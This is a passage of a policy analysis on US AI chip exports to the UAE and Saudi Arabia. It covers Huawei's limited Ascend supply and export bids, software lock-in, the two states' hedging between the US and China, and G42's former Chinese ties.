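Huawei could not fill the UAE quota even if it sent Abu Dhabi every chip it makes, but it could match the approvals that G42 and Humain received in November 2025 with a fifth of its production. Those who argue that China would replace US supply could fairly call the approvals the better comparison, since the quota is still mostly a plan.

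Chips for the Gulf would have to be diverted from Chinese customers, who already want more than they can get. After DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026 and optimised it for Chinese chips, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba rushed to order Huawei's Ascend 950s, according to Capacity's *DeepSeek V4 triggers scramble for Huawei AI chips* (2026). Huawei expects about $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year, based on orders from large Chinese technology firms, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* (2026). Beijing could tell Huawei to serve foreign governments first, but that would leave fewer chips for China's own AI companies.

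Huawei can't quickly make more AI chips because it is short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in most advanced AI chips. Chinese firms stockpiled more than ten million units of foreign memory before US controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch expects that stock to run out in 2026. If Huawei then has only Chinese-made memory, the total computing power of the chips it produces could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Other Chinese chip designers, such as Cambricon and Alibaba, compete for the same memory, so they add less to China's export capacity than one would expect from their number.

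Low prices could partly make up for weak performance. Sacks predicted in *David Sacks, President Trump's Czar On AI* (The Hugh Hewitt Show, 2025) that Huawei would grow large in its home market and then export chips cheaply worldwide. Epoch assumes a price of about $20,000 for the better version of Huawei's Ascend 950 and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the Nvidia chip does 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, and Huawei would have to charge about $6,000 to match it. But the two chips offer equal memory speed per dollar, and memory speed often limits how fast a finished model can produce text. Huawei could therefore compete sooner in running models than in training them, if its software were good enough.

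### How the answer has changed since May 2025

In mid-2025 Huawei had almost nothing to sell abroad. Epoch now estimates that it made 800,000 Ascend chips that year, while Chinese demand exceeded a million. A senior Trump administration official had put Huawei's 2025 capacity at only 200,000 AI chips, but that estimate left out 2.9 million processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do a chip's computing, which Huawei had obtained from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Huawei reserved its better 910C for Chinese buyers and offered foreigners the 910B, along with remote use of a large system in China. Remote use would let China supply computing power without exporting chips, but it would not give the Gulf governments the data centres they want at home.

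Forecasts for 2026 then rose. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* predicted that Chinese factories would soon make enough processors for the Ascend line, leaving memory as the main constraint. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* (2025) reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026. Epoch thinks Huawei will make only 430,000, because the 910C depends on leftover and smuggled foreign memory, but it also expects more than a million of the newer 950s. Most 950s use slower memory that China can make in quantity.

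Huawei has since become a more serious bidder:

- In June 2026 the head of its Latin American cloud business said the company was considering deploying Ascend chips in that region, according to Patrick (2026), in *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*.
- In August it offered Egypt 2,008 chips, including 1,408 from the top of the 950 range, and promised to finish the job in twelve months. Stan (2026), in *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters*, noted that this would be the first confirmed export of Ascend chips anywhere.
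- In September Malaysia was leaning towards the 910C for a state AI project worth about $494 million but had signed nothing, as Stan (2026), in *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning*, reported.
- Huawei plans to sell its next chip, the Ascend 960, from 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

So Huawei can now offer a small government project some of its best chips, which it could not do when Trump visited the Gulf. It still can't equip a campus on the scale of Stargate UAE, whose first phase will have about 250 times the computing power of the Egyptian bid.

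The Washington Examiner opinion piece *America’s sanctions are now China’s Huawei sales pitch* argues that US restrictions helped bring this about, since controls that slow Chinese companies at home can help them find customers abroad. This is partly right, because a Chinese market without Nvidia gives Huawei guaranteed sales. But US controls on memory and chipmaking machines are the main reason Huawei has so few chips to export. Loosening those controls would probably increase Huawei's exports more than tightening limits on Nvidia's sales to the Gulf would.

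### Whether Chinese chips in the Gulf would hurt the United States

The effect of a Huawei sale depends on which American interest is at stake. If the aim is for American companies to have more compute than Chinese ones, a Huawei sale to Riyadh in 2026 would help, because a Chinese AI developer would go without those chips. The sale would also bring Huawei little money. At Epoch's assumed price, the whole Egyptian order is worth about $40 million, or 0.3 percent of the AI chip revenue Huawei expects this year.

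Sacks cares more about which country's technology the world builds on. By his own measure, the US lead in chips looks safe. In Epoch's optimistic scenario for Huawei, the company produces 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents in 2030, the end of Sacks's five-year period. Nvidia should already be making nearly 100 million in 2028. Even if Nvidia's output then stopped growing, Huawei would account for at most about 15 percent of the two companies' combined computing output in 2030. No decision Washington makes about the Gulf could realistically give Chinese chips 80 percent of the market by then.

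The comparison with 5G fails for the same reason. Huawei could make enough mobile-network equipment for much of the world and sell it at a low price, but it can't yet do that with AI chips.

Even a small sale would pose a security risk. The Washington Examiner piece says Huawei designed its Egyptian proposal for military, surveillance and other government uses. A similar Chinese-built system in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh could expose sensitive data, including data the United States shares with a security partner, and might tie the local security services to Chinese suppliers for years. A few thousand chips would be enough to do this, so Huawei's low production is less reassuring here.

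### What American chips push out

Egypt is the clearest case of American chips beating Huawei. The US State Department began assembling a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft, and the Egyptian government announced a 200 MW data centre built on Nvidia technology soon after Xi Jinping visited Cairo in September 2026. *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington* (Lee, 2026) values the project at $1 billion. At Epoch's typical cost per gigawatt, a site that size would cost nearly $6 billion, so the announcement may cover only a first stage. Still, a credible American offer appears to have changed the outcome. Other governments also learned from the episode that a Huawei bid is a good way to get Washington's attention.

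Plentiful American supply makes a Huawei order less necessary, but Malaysia's case suggests that it does not prevent one. Malaysia already has the large Nusajaya data centre, yet its government may still buy Huawei chips for a project of its own. American and Chinese AI chips would then be running in the same country.

AI chips are also only one part of what Sacks calls the technology stack, and the rest of the Chinese stack is already in the Gulf. In mid-2025 TAMM, the Abu Dhabi government's public services platform, relied on Tencent's cloud, and Huawei Cloud was helping the Saudi government with a big-data project, according to Lawfare. Lee cites a database that lists dozens of agreements involving Chinese technology companies in the two countries since 2018. Huawei agreed in 2020 to develop AI for Arabic text and speech in Saudi Arabia, Alibaba Cloud works on Saudi smart-city projects,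 and Baidu signed partnerships on cloud computing and self-driving cars in both countries in 2023.

Lee concludes that this Chinese presence is broader than it is deep. The largest contract with a published value is a $206 million joint venture with the facial-recognition company SenseTime, announced in 2022, and much of the work involves surveillance and city services rather than large-scale computing. But the published values are incomplete, because the companies have not disclosed the terms of many of the agreements. Money is also not the only measure of depth, since a cloud that holds a government's records may be harder to replace than a larger but more ordinary purchase.

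Selling Nvidia chips displaces Chinese technology in only part of this stack. An AI data centre with American chips replaces one with Ascend chips, because a buyer has little reason to pay for both. The sale may also draw some government work away from Chinese clouds, but only if an American or local cloud company offers a comparable service and someone moves the data. It does not affect the Huawei equipment that operators in both countries used to build part of their 5G networks, because an Nvidia processor does not do the job of a base station.

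American chips in the Gulf may even benefit Chinese models by providing more machines to run them on. DeepSeek and Alibaba release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These models run well on American chips, partly because Chinese developers still use Nvidia hardware when they can get it. The UAE's K2 Think, for example, started from an Alibaba model and ran on chips from the American company Cerebras.

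Sacks counts DeepSeek's models as part of the Chinese stack, so a data centre in Abu Dhabi that runs them on Nvidia chips would add to the market share of both sides. Models are the part of his measure where the United States could lose, because copying a model costs almost nothing and isn't limited by Huawei's shortage of memory. Chip exports can't prevent that, so American companies would have to offer models that Gulf users prefer, at a price they accept, and give them enough control over their data.

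Fast Company's *Can Trump's AI diplomacy succeed or is it doomed to fail* (2025) goes further and argues that no quantity of American chips will win the Gulf states away from China. That is almost certainly right if it means a general break, since both governments have strong reasons to keep trading with China. But Washington can keep Huawei out of the largest AI data centres without such a break, and so far it has. *UAE's use of American GPUs makes US tech a 'dominant standard'* (Combs, 2026) reports that in March 2026 Sacks called the decision to sell to the UAE a turning point in making American technology dominant. But Nvidia dominated the market long before that decision, and Stargate UAE had not yet opened when he spoke.

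### Whether the first supplier keeps the customer

Supporters of fast sales can accept that Huawei has few chips today and still reasonably argue that even a few could decide who gets the larger orders later. In July 2025, some Trump officials wanted to approve the Gulf deals quickly because they feared that Huawei would lock in customers with small shipments and follow with large ones when its factories caught up.

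Lock-in comes mostly from software. Programmers use Nvidia's chips through CUDA, a set of tools and libraries that Nvidia and outside developers have improved for many years. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, works differently, so a team that switches between them has to rewrite or retune the code that deals directly with the chip, then find the errors and recover the lost speed. Each new user also makes a system more attractive to the next, because more tools and trained people become available. Sacks described this on The Hugh Hewitt Show as "powerful lock in".

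DeepSeek's experience shows the strength and limits of this effect. According to Epoch, the company tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, could not complete a training run even with Huawei's engineers on hand, and went back to Nvidia. Yet by April 2026 it had optimised V4 for Chinese chips. China as a whole moved even faster. Nvidia supplied the vast majority of the country's AI chips about eighteen months before Tom's Hardware published its report, and its chief executive has since confirmed that its share has fallen to zero. Hundreds of thousands of Chinese developers knew CUDA and, by Sacks's own account, preferred it, but this did not protect Nvidia's position once US controls and Chinese policy both worked against it.

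This makes lock-in a weak reason to rush licences for the UAE. Emirati developers already work mainly with American chips. If switching is hard, another six months' wait for a licence will not make them abandon CUDA. A small Huawei installation would not bind them for long if switching is easy, and they would have to choose a supplier again when the chips wore out. Lock-in is a more reasonable worry for a government that is building a system from nothing and buys chips, cloud and technical support together. Egypt and Malaysia fit that description, and the Saudi authority that talked to Huawei in 2025 may too.

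Other officials drew the opposite conclusion from Huawei's small offers. They argued that because Huawei had only a few thousand inferior chips to sell, Washington had time to settle security terms before any large shipments. The evidence since then suggests they were right about the timing. Shipments to G42 and Humain were delayed until at least November 2025, and neither government is known to have bought any of Huawei's Ascend chips in the meantime.

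### How much of the argument survives

The United States has good reason to offer the Gulf states a dependable supply of chips for their own government and commercial needs. If it refused even that, Huawei could probably win some sensitive public projects now and could win larger ones towards the end of the decade. In Epoch's optimistic scenario for 2030, filling the reported UAE quota for a year would take only 7 to 10 percent of Huawei's production, whereas in 2026 it would take more than Huawei's entire production.

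But the United States can close off that opening with tens of thousands of chips a year, rather than 500,000. China is several years from being able to supply that many, so the fear of Chinese backfill does not justify the size of the Emirati deal or the hurry to complete it. The case for both has to rest on what the Gulf adds to American computing power. If Washington also wants Chinese clouds and network equipment out of Gulf government systems, it will have to ask for that separately, because the two governments can buy American chips and still keep their other Chinese technology.

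## What makes a partner reliable, and the two governments' record between Washington and Beijing

The Gulf deals put American chips under the jurisdiction of two foreign governments for years. Whether that is wise depends partly on how reliable those governments are, a word that people in this debate use for at least four things:

- The partner shares American aims, which here means that it wants the United States to stay ahead of China in AI.
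- The partner keeps the terms it has agreed to, whatever it would privately prefer.
- The partner can protect what it receives from thieves, smugglers and spies.
- The partner stays on course when its ruler changes or the bargain becomes less profitable.

A government can pass one of these tests and fail another. One that doesn't care whether America or China wins may still honour a contract if breaking it would do too much harm to its own interests, and an honest government with weak customs controls may lose chips it meant to guard. Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a government is unable or unwilling to enforce a rule, which matters because training and equipment can help only if it is unable. The Congressional Research Service's *The United Arab Emirates (UAE)* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, describes Emirati enforcement of sanctions as notoriously uneven and attributes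 this to both capacity and policy.

Turkey shows that even a treaty ally can have such a mixed record. It joined NATO in 1952 but agreed in 2017 to buy Russia's S-400 air-defence system, and it received the first parts in July 2019. Within days the United States removed Turkey from the F-35 fighter programme, fearing that Russia could use the S-400 to learn how to detect the aircraft. Yet the purchase did not violate the North Atlantic Treaty, which does not restrict where members buy weapons. Turkey also continued to host American forces and a NATO missile-defence radar, and it supplied Ukraine with armed drones.

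So Turkey kept to its treaty terms but failed, in Washington's judgement, to protect the F-35's secrets. The alliance did not stop Turkey from buying the missiles, and it kept them for years after losing the jets. For the Gulf, this suggests that a general title such as "ally" is weak evidence that a state will protect a particular technology, and that specific terms for that technology are a better assurance.

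### What the two states formally are

Neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia has a mutual defence treaty with the United States. Such a treaty would need the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. Both countries hold lesser designations, which have similar names but different legal bases.

The UAE signed a defence cooperation agreement with the United States in 1994 that covers joint exercises and the storage of American equipment on its territory, according to the UAE Embassy in Washington. A new 15-year version took effect in May 2019, and the Congressional Research Service notes that it is not a mutual defence treaty. In September 2024 President Biden made the UAE a Major Defense Partner, a title that only India had held until then, in the White House's *Joint Statement by President Biden and President Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan* (2024). The statement promised closer cooperation through joint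 training and exercises but gave few other details, according to *Defence and Connectivity*, from the British defence think tank RUSI. It was a political declaration with no fixed list of legal benefits.

The title still had a practical effect. BIS cited it as one of two reasons for moving the UAE into country group A:5, alongside NATO members, in July 2026, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. The other was Emirati support for US national security interests, including in the Iran war.

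Saudi Arabia is a major non-NATO ally, a status that Congress created. Trump announced the designation in November 2025 and made it formally on 13 January 2026 (*Presidential Determination on Designation of the Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, Federal Register, 2026). The status gives a country access to surplus US military equipment and to joint research and training, but it does not commit the United States to defend that country, according to the trade site Nordic Defence Sector. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) says it also simplifies some requirements for commercial arms sales, particularly for space-related work. A president can end the status after giving Congress 30 days' notice. The United States and Saudi Arabia also signed a Strategic Defense Agreement, which the House Republican Policy Committee says affirms the United States as Saudi Arabia's primary partner.

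Saudi Arabia's title therefore has a firmer legal basis, but the UAE has better access to AI chips because its approved companies no longer need licences. The published terms of both titles set out what Washington may provide, but do not oblige either state to side with it against China. Dan Shapiro, a former US ambassador to Israel, complained to Jewish Insider that the Saudi deals came without guarantees to limit military cooperation with China and Russia.

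### Trade and oil

Trade between China and the six monarchies of the Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC), which include the UAE and Saudi Arabia, grew from $10 billion in 2000 to about $288 billion in 2024, according to *China and the Gulf states beyond the Iran war* (Meiton and Jerdén, 2026). The paper also cites a lower estimate of $257 billion, which is still slightly more than the GCC's trade with the European Union, Britain and the United States combined. Chinese customs data put the UAE's and Saudi Arabia's trade with China at roughly $100 billion each. By comparison, the UAE's trade with the United States was $39 billion in 2025.

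Oil makes up much of the Gulf states' trade with China. The GCC states supply about a third of China's imported crude, or nearly 4 million barrels a day at the 2025 level of imports, and they would struggle to find other buyers for so much oil quickly. *Imports and Influence* (Leber 2025), a Carnegie Endowment article, shows that GCC imports from China have nearly tripled since 2008, while imports from the United States stopped growing around 2012. Between 2018 and 2023, when the region was adopting 5G, almost 80 percent of its imported mobile base stations came from China.

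Trade with China alone is poor evidence that a partner is unreliable, since Japan, South Korea and Germany also trade heavily with China and are American treaty allies. But Leber argues that it makes Gulf governments less willing to align with Washington outside core security matters such as buying weapons. In February 2026, Anwar Gargash, diplomatic adviser to the UAE's president, called for "controlled competition" between the United States and China, according to News On AIR's *Relationship between US & China is a key barometer of global stability* (2026). That position is sensible for a country that does business with both, but it does not amount to wanting the United States to win.

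### Exercises, a port and missiles

The UAE's air force trains regularly with China's. In August 2026 the two were preparing for their fourth exercise in four years, according to Al-Monitor's *UAE-China air drills deepen with fourth Falcon Shield exercise* (2026). China's defence ministry publicly confirmed the exercise. The first two took place in 2023 and 2024 at Hotan, in China's Xinjiang region. The Levant Files blog post *The Chinese Are Coming* (2026) reports that the UAE sent French-made Mirage fighters and an Airbus tanker. This kept American-made fighters away from Chinese sensors. The third exercise, in December 2025, is harder to dismiss because China sent fighters and airborne radar planes to the UAE, which hosts US forces.

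Saudi Arabia's known exercises with China have been smaller. The two countries' naval special forces trained together in 2019 and 2023 in the Blue Sword series, which both governments announced.

The most serious allegation against the UAE concerns Khalifa Port in Abu Dhabi. The Chinese state shipping company COSCO and the local port authority openly run a container terminal there, which *From Abu Dhabi to Hainan* (People's Daily Online, 2026) calls a flagship Belt and Road project. In November 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported that US intelligence agencies suspected China of secretly building a military facility at the port. The UAE denied ever agreeing to host a Chinese base. Gargash confirmed in December 2021 that work had stopped at Washington's request but said the facilities were not military. In April 2023 The Washington Post, citing leaked US intelligence documents, reported that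 construction had resumed by December 2022.

The commercial terminal and the 2021 halt are confirmed, while the military purpose and the resumption are only reported. Leber wrote in October 2025 that China still had no permanent military presence in the Gulf. If the leaked documents are right, the UAE made a concession under pressure and reversed it about a year later, which should worry a supplier of chips. The Emirati denial does not settle the matter, because the UAE also denies backing the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group in Sudan's civil war, even though UN monitors have implicated it and Biden officials reportedly confirmed to members of Congress that it had a role in weapons transfers.

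Saudi Arabia's most sensitive dealings with China concern ballistic missiles. It bought Chinese DF-3 missiles in the 1980s and displayed them in a parade in 2014. In December 2021 CNN reported that US intelligence agencies believed the kingdom was now making its own ballistic missiles with Chinese help. China's foreign ministry did not confirm the report but said the two countries' military trade was lawful.

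Leber finds that Gulf states tend to buy Chinese weapons when Washington and its other partners have refused to sell them similar ones. On this reading, Riyadh bought the missiles because it won't let an American refusal decide which weapons it owns, not because it prefers China. It could take the same view of AI chips.

### Two disputes over the F-35

Washington has twice had to decide whether a Gulf state's ties to China should keep it from buying the F-35. The UAE signed for up to 50 F-35s and 18 armed drones in January 2021, in the last hours of Trump's first term. The Biden administration paused the sale, partly because of the UAE's relations with China. The UAE withdrew later that year, citing cost and restrictions on how it could use the jets. Leber says the UAE gave up the F-35 rather than address American concerns about China.

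In the Saudi case, the State Department approved the sale of 48 F-35s for $24.3 billion in September 2026, subject to review by Congress (Morganbesser, 2026, *Saudi Arabia notches win with F-35 sale*). It did so even though US intelligence officers had raised concerns about Chinese espionage (The Irish Times, 2026, *Trump administration approves $24bn sale of F-35 jets to Saudi Arabia*). Defence Matters, a small specialist outlet, describes a Defense Intelligence Agency assessment that a Saudi fleet could give China a way to obtain sensitive software or design data. These are officials' judgements about a future risk, and no public evidence shows that Saudi Arabia has passed American military secrets to China.

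The Emirati dispute is a useful precedent for AI chips because the UAE rejected terms it disliked instead of accepting and then breaking them. That counts in its favour as a contract partner, though it also suggests that the UAE's aims differ from Washington's. It made the opposite choice on AI, when G42 gave up Huawei in return for Microsoft's investment and the prospect of American chips. Abu Dhabi will evidently give up Chinese ties for American technology in some cases but not in others.

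### Votes and summits

At the UN, neither government consistently votes with Washington when Russia or China is the subject. The table gives four recorded votes from 2022.

| Vote | United States | China | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 February, Security Council: condemn Russia's invasion of Ukraine | For | Abstained | Abstained | Not a member |
| 2 March, General Assembly: demand Russian withdrawal | For | Abstained | For | For |
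| 7 April, General Assembly: suspend Russia from the Human Rights Council | For | Against | Abstained | Abstained |
| 6 October, Human Rights Council: debate the situation in Xinjiang | For | Against | Against | Not a member |

Only the October vote, on whether to hold a debate on China's treatment of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people, concerned China directly, and the UAE sided with Beijing. In 2019, both states had also signed a letter defending Chinese policy in Xinjiang. Four votes from one year are a small sample, and three of them reflect relations with Russia more than with China. Still, the record suggests that American negotiators should not expect public support from either state on a question that Beijing considers vital.

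The UAE has gone further than Saudi Arabia in joining rival groups. It is a member of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes China and Russia, while Saudi Arabia had neither accepted nor declined its invitation when Leber wrote in October 2025. In January 2026 the UAE joined Pax Silica, the US State Department's initiative on AI and supply-chain security. In September 2026 its crown prince attended the BRICS summit in New Delhi.

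### What hedging means

A state hedges when it keeps useful ties with two rival powers so that it does not depend wholly on either. Ties count as hedging only if they serve this purpose. Selling oil to China because China pays well is ordinary trade, but keeping up a relationship with China in case the United States proves undependable is hedging. Unlike a neutral state, which avoids commitments to both sides, a hedging state makes commitments to both.

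The Emirati government denies that it is hedging between the United States and China. Its ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, said in a May 2026 speech published by the UAE Embassy, "The UAE is all in on American tech. We are not hedging."

Scholars of the region mostly expect hedging to last. Meiton and Jerdén predict that the GCC states will keep hedging because the Iran war has reduced their trust in the United States without making China an alternative protector. China even abstained when the UN Security Council condemned Iran's attacks on Gulf states in March 2026 (Ghanem 2026). The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, describes an Emirati "split lens", in which China offers investment, technology and trade while the United States provides deterrence and safe sea lanes. If that is right, hedging would outlast any one president or war, because neither power can supply everything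 the UAE wants.

The Chinese scholar Wang Zhen, of the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, took a similar view in *阿聯酋獲美“芯片分紅”，對海灣格局和中東中企有何影響* (2026), an interview with the Hong Kong news site 香港新闻网. He expected Chinese technology companies to lose some business in the UAE because of the July 2026 export rule, but he thought they would keep a large role there in drones and in the power equipment that AI data centres need.

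Al Otaiba was talking about technology and the scholars are describing foreign policy as a whole, so they disagree less than it seems. The scholars are right about foreign policy. On 13 July 2026, three days after BIS announced the export rule, the Emirati minister Sultan Al Jaber celebrated more than 40 years of partnership with China in China Daily's *A partnership through thick and thin* (2026). The joint air exercise followed in August. In October the presidential envoy Khaldoon Al Mubarak held talks with China's foreign minister in Beijing, according to The National's *Khaldoon Al Mubarak meets China's Wang Yi to strengthen bilateral ties* (2026). Al Mubarak also runs Mubadala, the sovereign fund that co-founded MGX and owns most of GlobalFoundries, so he oversees some of the UAE's largest American technology investments as well as its relations with Beijing.

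The evidence does not yet show whether the UAE has made a lasting choice of American technology or is hedging. Its preference for Nvidia proves little for now, because Huawei has had so little to offer. If the choice is lasting, the UAE should keep refusing Huawei's AI chips once they are good and plentiful, and it should move government systems off Chinese clouds without asking for a new American concession each time. If it is hedging, it will probably want a Chinese supplier in reserve as soon as one is good enough, perhaps starting with a small order for a ministry.

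The UAE's reaction to an American refusal would be better evidence of how firm its commitment is. The UAE ordered 80 French Rafale fighters in December 2021, days before it suspended the F-35 talks, so it could reduce its dependence on the United States without turning to China. Leber finds that Gulf states generally have done the same, buying mostly from European suppliers when they have moved away from American ones. But no European company makes a substitute for Nvidia's best chips. If Washington cut off supply for long, the UAE's realistic choices would be to wait or to turn to China.

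A hedging state can still keep its agreements, and has a reason to, because it wants to remain on good terms with both powers. The larger danger is that it will change course later, since hedging is meant to make that easier.

### How the two states differ

The UAE has done more than Saudi Arabia both to satisfy Washington and to worry it. It halted work at Khalifa Port, and G42 removed Huawei equipment, but the UAE also trains with the Chinese air force and belongs to BRICS. During the COVID-19 pandemic it quickly adopted China's Sinopharm vaccine, while Saudi Arabia held back for months. Middle East Eye's *How the UAE keeps the US close while hedging against it* cites US and Arab officials who say the UAE faces few consequences in Washington for its sensitive Chinese projects, which, if true, gives it little reason to drop them.

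Saudi Arabia has been more cautious in diplomacy and has a shorter record in AI, so there is less evidence about how it would treat American technology. It has also sought extra protection closer to home. In September 2025 it signed a mutual defence agreement with Pakistan, and the two countries have since been working with Turkey on regional security. Pakistan imports most of its weapons from China, so Chinese arms may eventually help defend Saudi Arabia even if Beijing never promises to protect it.

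In both countries a few people decide foreign policy, which makes it hard to judge how consistent that policy will be. Mohammed bin Salman was 40 when he visited the White House in November 2025 and could rule Saudi Arabia for decades. That reduces the risk from a succession, but Saudi policy could change whenever he changes his mind. The UAE's designated successor is the president's son Khaled, who represented his country at the BRICS summit. A photograph in Chatham House's *China will benefit from the Iran war* (2026) shows him meeting Xi Jinping in Beijing in April 2026. He would probably continue the present policy, including the UAE's ties with China.

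The two governments are also rivals. They have backed competing factions in Yemen and Sudan, and in May 2026 the UAE left OPEC, the oil producers' group whose leading member is Saudi Arabia. Washington can't count on a commitment from one to bind the other. If it grants one a favour, the other may demand the same, and Saudi Arabia has good reason to ask for the licence-free chips that Abu Dhabi now gets.

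## The Chinese ties of the Gulf AI companies

G42 and Humain will own American chips themselves, so their dealings with Chinese firms are better evidence of how they will treat those chips than their governments' trade figures or UN votes. G42, which has the longer record, built its early systems with Huawei and invested in ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, then announced a break with China to get American chips. People in Washington still disagree about how complete the break was.

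### How G42 began

Sheikh Tahnoon founded G42 in 2018, according to The Wire China, a business magazine that reviewed the company's records in November 2023. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, is a native of China who studied in Hawaii, according to a July 2026 Wall Street Journal investigation that Nasha Niva's *How the CIA decided* summarises. He became chief technology officer of MicroStrategy, a Virginia software company, and moved to the UAE in 2015 to run Pegasus, a subsidiary of the Emirati company DarkMatter.

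Much of the later suspicion goes back to DarkMatter, which hired former American intelligence staff and helped the Emirati authorities spy on activists, journalists and rival states. The surveillance also reached American citizens. Xiao and G42 then helped create ToTok, a messaging app that the Emirati government used to spy on millions of phones, as a New York Times investigation found. Both operations served Abu Dhabi rather than Beijing, so they are not evidence that G42 passed technology to China, but they make it hard to treat G42 as an ordinary commercial company.

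The Chinese connections predate G42. The Wire China found that Pegasus opened a Beijing subsidiary in 2015 and agreed with Huawei in 2017 to develop smart-city and public-safety technology. G42 later set up two companies in China under its chief investment officer, a former executive of the Chinese AI firm Yitu. The US sanctioned Yitu in 2019 for allegedly helping to surveil Uyghurs. During the pandemic, G42 ran a vaccine trial with the Chinese drug company Sinopharm and announced a testing laboratory with the genomics company BGI. G42's $10 billion investment arm, 42XFund, had an office in Shanghai and took a $100 million stake in ByteDance in 2023.

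Huawei was the most deeply involved Chinese company. In the early 2020s, its engineers moved freely through Abu Dhabi's most sensitive technology sites while designing large AI training centres, according to WIRED's *A Spymaster Sheikh Controls a $1.5 Trillion Fortune*. Many Gulf organisations bought from Huawei in those years, but G42 stood out because it was a company under the national security adviser that had Chinese suppliers, managers, investments and research partners while also seeking the best American technology.

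### What American officials and lawmakers alleged

On 27 November 2023, The New York Times reported that US intelligence agencies feared China could obtain sensitive American technology through G42. The CIA had written a classified profile of G42's CEO, Xiao, but its conclusions are not public, according to The Decoder. On 29 November, Xiao told a conference in Abu Dhabi that he had not finished reading the article. *The UAE's leading AI CEO addresses bombshell New York Times report* (Gordon, 2023) reports that Xiao said G42 kept its American partners' data safe, but conceded that it lost control of data and models once they reached a customer. He also confirmed that he had given up US citizenship to become an Emirati.

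In January 2024, Mike Gallagher, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2024), asked the Commerce Department to consider putting G42 and 13 subsidiaries and affiliates on the Entity List, its export blacklist. He wrote that Xiao belonged to a network of companies that supported China's military and its human rights abuses. His letter cited documents the committee had reviewed, but it also relied on the Times and The Wire China, so it is only partly independent of them.

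The committee's web summary, *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on AI Firm Ties to PRC Military* (2024), accuses a scientist with links to G42 of stealing research funded by the US military. The letter itself says only that he did military-funded research in California while taking part in a Chinese talent programme that obliges its members to acquire technology for Beijing.

G42 denied the Times's report. It said it had followed a strategy "not to engage with Chinese companies" since 2022, according to Bloomberg's *Abu Dhabi AI Firm G42 to Pare Back China Presence* (2024). This seems inconsistent with 42XFund's 2023 purchase of the ByteDance stake. Talal Al Kaissi, a G42 executive, had also told the Times that the firm was still working with Microsoft to replace Chinese hardware. The denial may be right about espionage, but it overstated how early G42 had turned away from China.

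The most serious allegation became public in October 2025, when the Financial Times reported that US agencies had obtained intelligence in 2022 that G42 had given China technology, which China then used to extend the range of its air-to-air missiles. *China used Emirati tech to upgrade missiles, Biden spies claimed* (Sevastopulo, 2025) attributes this to six people familiar with the intelligence. Two of them said the technology went to Huawei, two people identified the missiles as the PL-15 and PL-17, and two said the technology included software to optimise the missiles' flight. American officials believed the upgrade would give Chinese pilots more time to target US fighters in a war over Taiwan, according to Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles*.

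G42 called the allegations "false and defamatory" and said it was baseless to suggest that it had leaked technology to its own supplier. Huawei said the claim was entirely untrue. The newspaper found no evidence that the transfer would have broken any law and could not establish whether G42 knew of a military use. A few of the American officials who knew of the intelligence were cautious about it.

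Given so many separate sources, the intelligence probably existed, but it may have been wrong. Politicians have already stretched the story. *American National Security for Sale*, a 2026 report by Senate Banking Democrats on the Trump family's business with the UAE, describes agencies catching G42 providing "U.S. technology", but Sevastopulo's article does not identify the technology as American. Any transfer took place before G42 promised to leave China, so it is a reason to demand strict terms, not proof that G42 has broken them. It would also have involved software or know-how, which an inspector counting chips would not notice.

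### The removal of Huawei's equipment

The pressure on G42 began months before newspapers reported it. In spring 2023 Alan Estevez, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, told Tahnoon in Abu Dhabi that the UAE would have to choose between American and Chinese technology, according to the Journal's investigation. In June, American officials gave Tahnoon a list of demands that included an independent audit of G42, and he accepted them.

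In December 2023, Xiao told the Financial Times, "We cannot work with both sides," and G42 said it would drop its Chinese hardware suppliers (Fortune, 2023). Over the following months, the company removed $150 million of Huawei equipment. Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024. *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft's investment* (Lim, 2024) reports that White House technology adviser Tarun Chhabra welcomed the deal that June because it had pushed out Huawei.

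G42 spent money to replace its Huawei equipment and lost a supplier that had designed much of its infrastructure, but it gained much more in return. Microsoft's investment alone was ten times the value of the equipment. The 35,000 chips that G42 won approval for in November 2025 would cost $1.4 billion, more than nine times the value of the equipment, at the $40,000 that Epoch AI assumes for one of Nvidia's B300 chips. The removal was therefore a concession that also benefited G42. This makes the removal believable, but it also means that G42's motive for staying away from Huawei depends on American chips continuing to arrive.

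### Where the Chinese investments went

In February 2024 Xiao told Bloomberg that G42 had divested all its Chinese investments and no longer needed a physical presence in China. The Financial Times' *Abu Dhabi AI group G42 sells its China stakes to appease US* reports that 42XFund confirmed the sale but would not discuss individual deals or the size of its Chinese portfolio. Two people with knowledge of the sale said it included the ByteDance shares.

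Five months later, Bloomberg (2024) reported that Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment company, had taken over the management of 42XFund, which held stakes in units of ByteDance and the online retailer JD.com. A G42 subsidiary had previously managed the fund, according to EnterpriseAM. Lunate is linked to G42 through its owner, International Holding Company, a conglomerate that Tahnoon chairs. The conglomerate's majority owner is Royal Group, which is Tahnoon's private investment firm and G42's parent company.

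Xiao's statement and Bloomberg's report could both be accurate if G42 transferred the fund, with its Chinese shares, to a sister company. G42 would then have given up the investments, but Tahnoon would have kept them.

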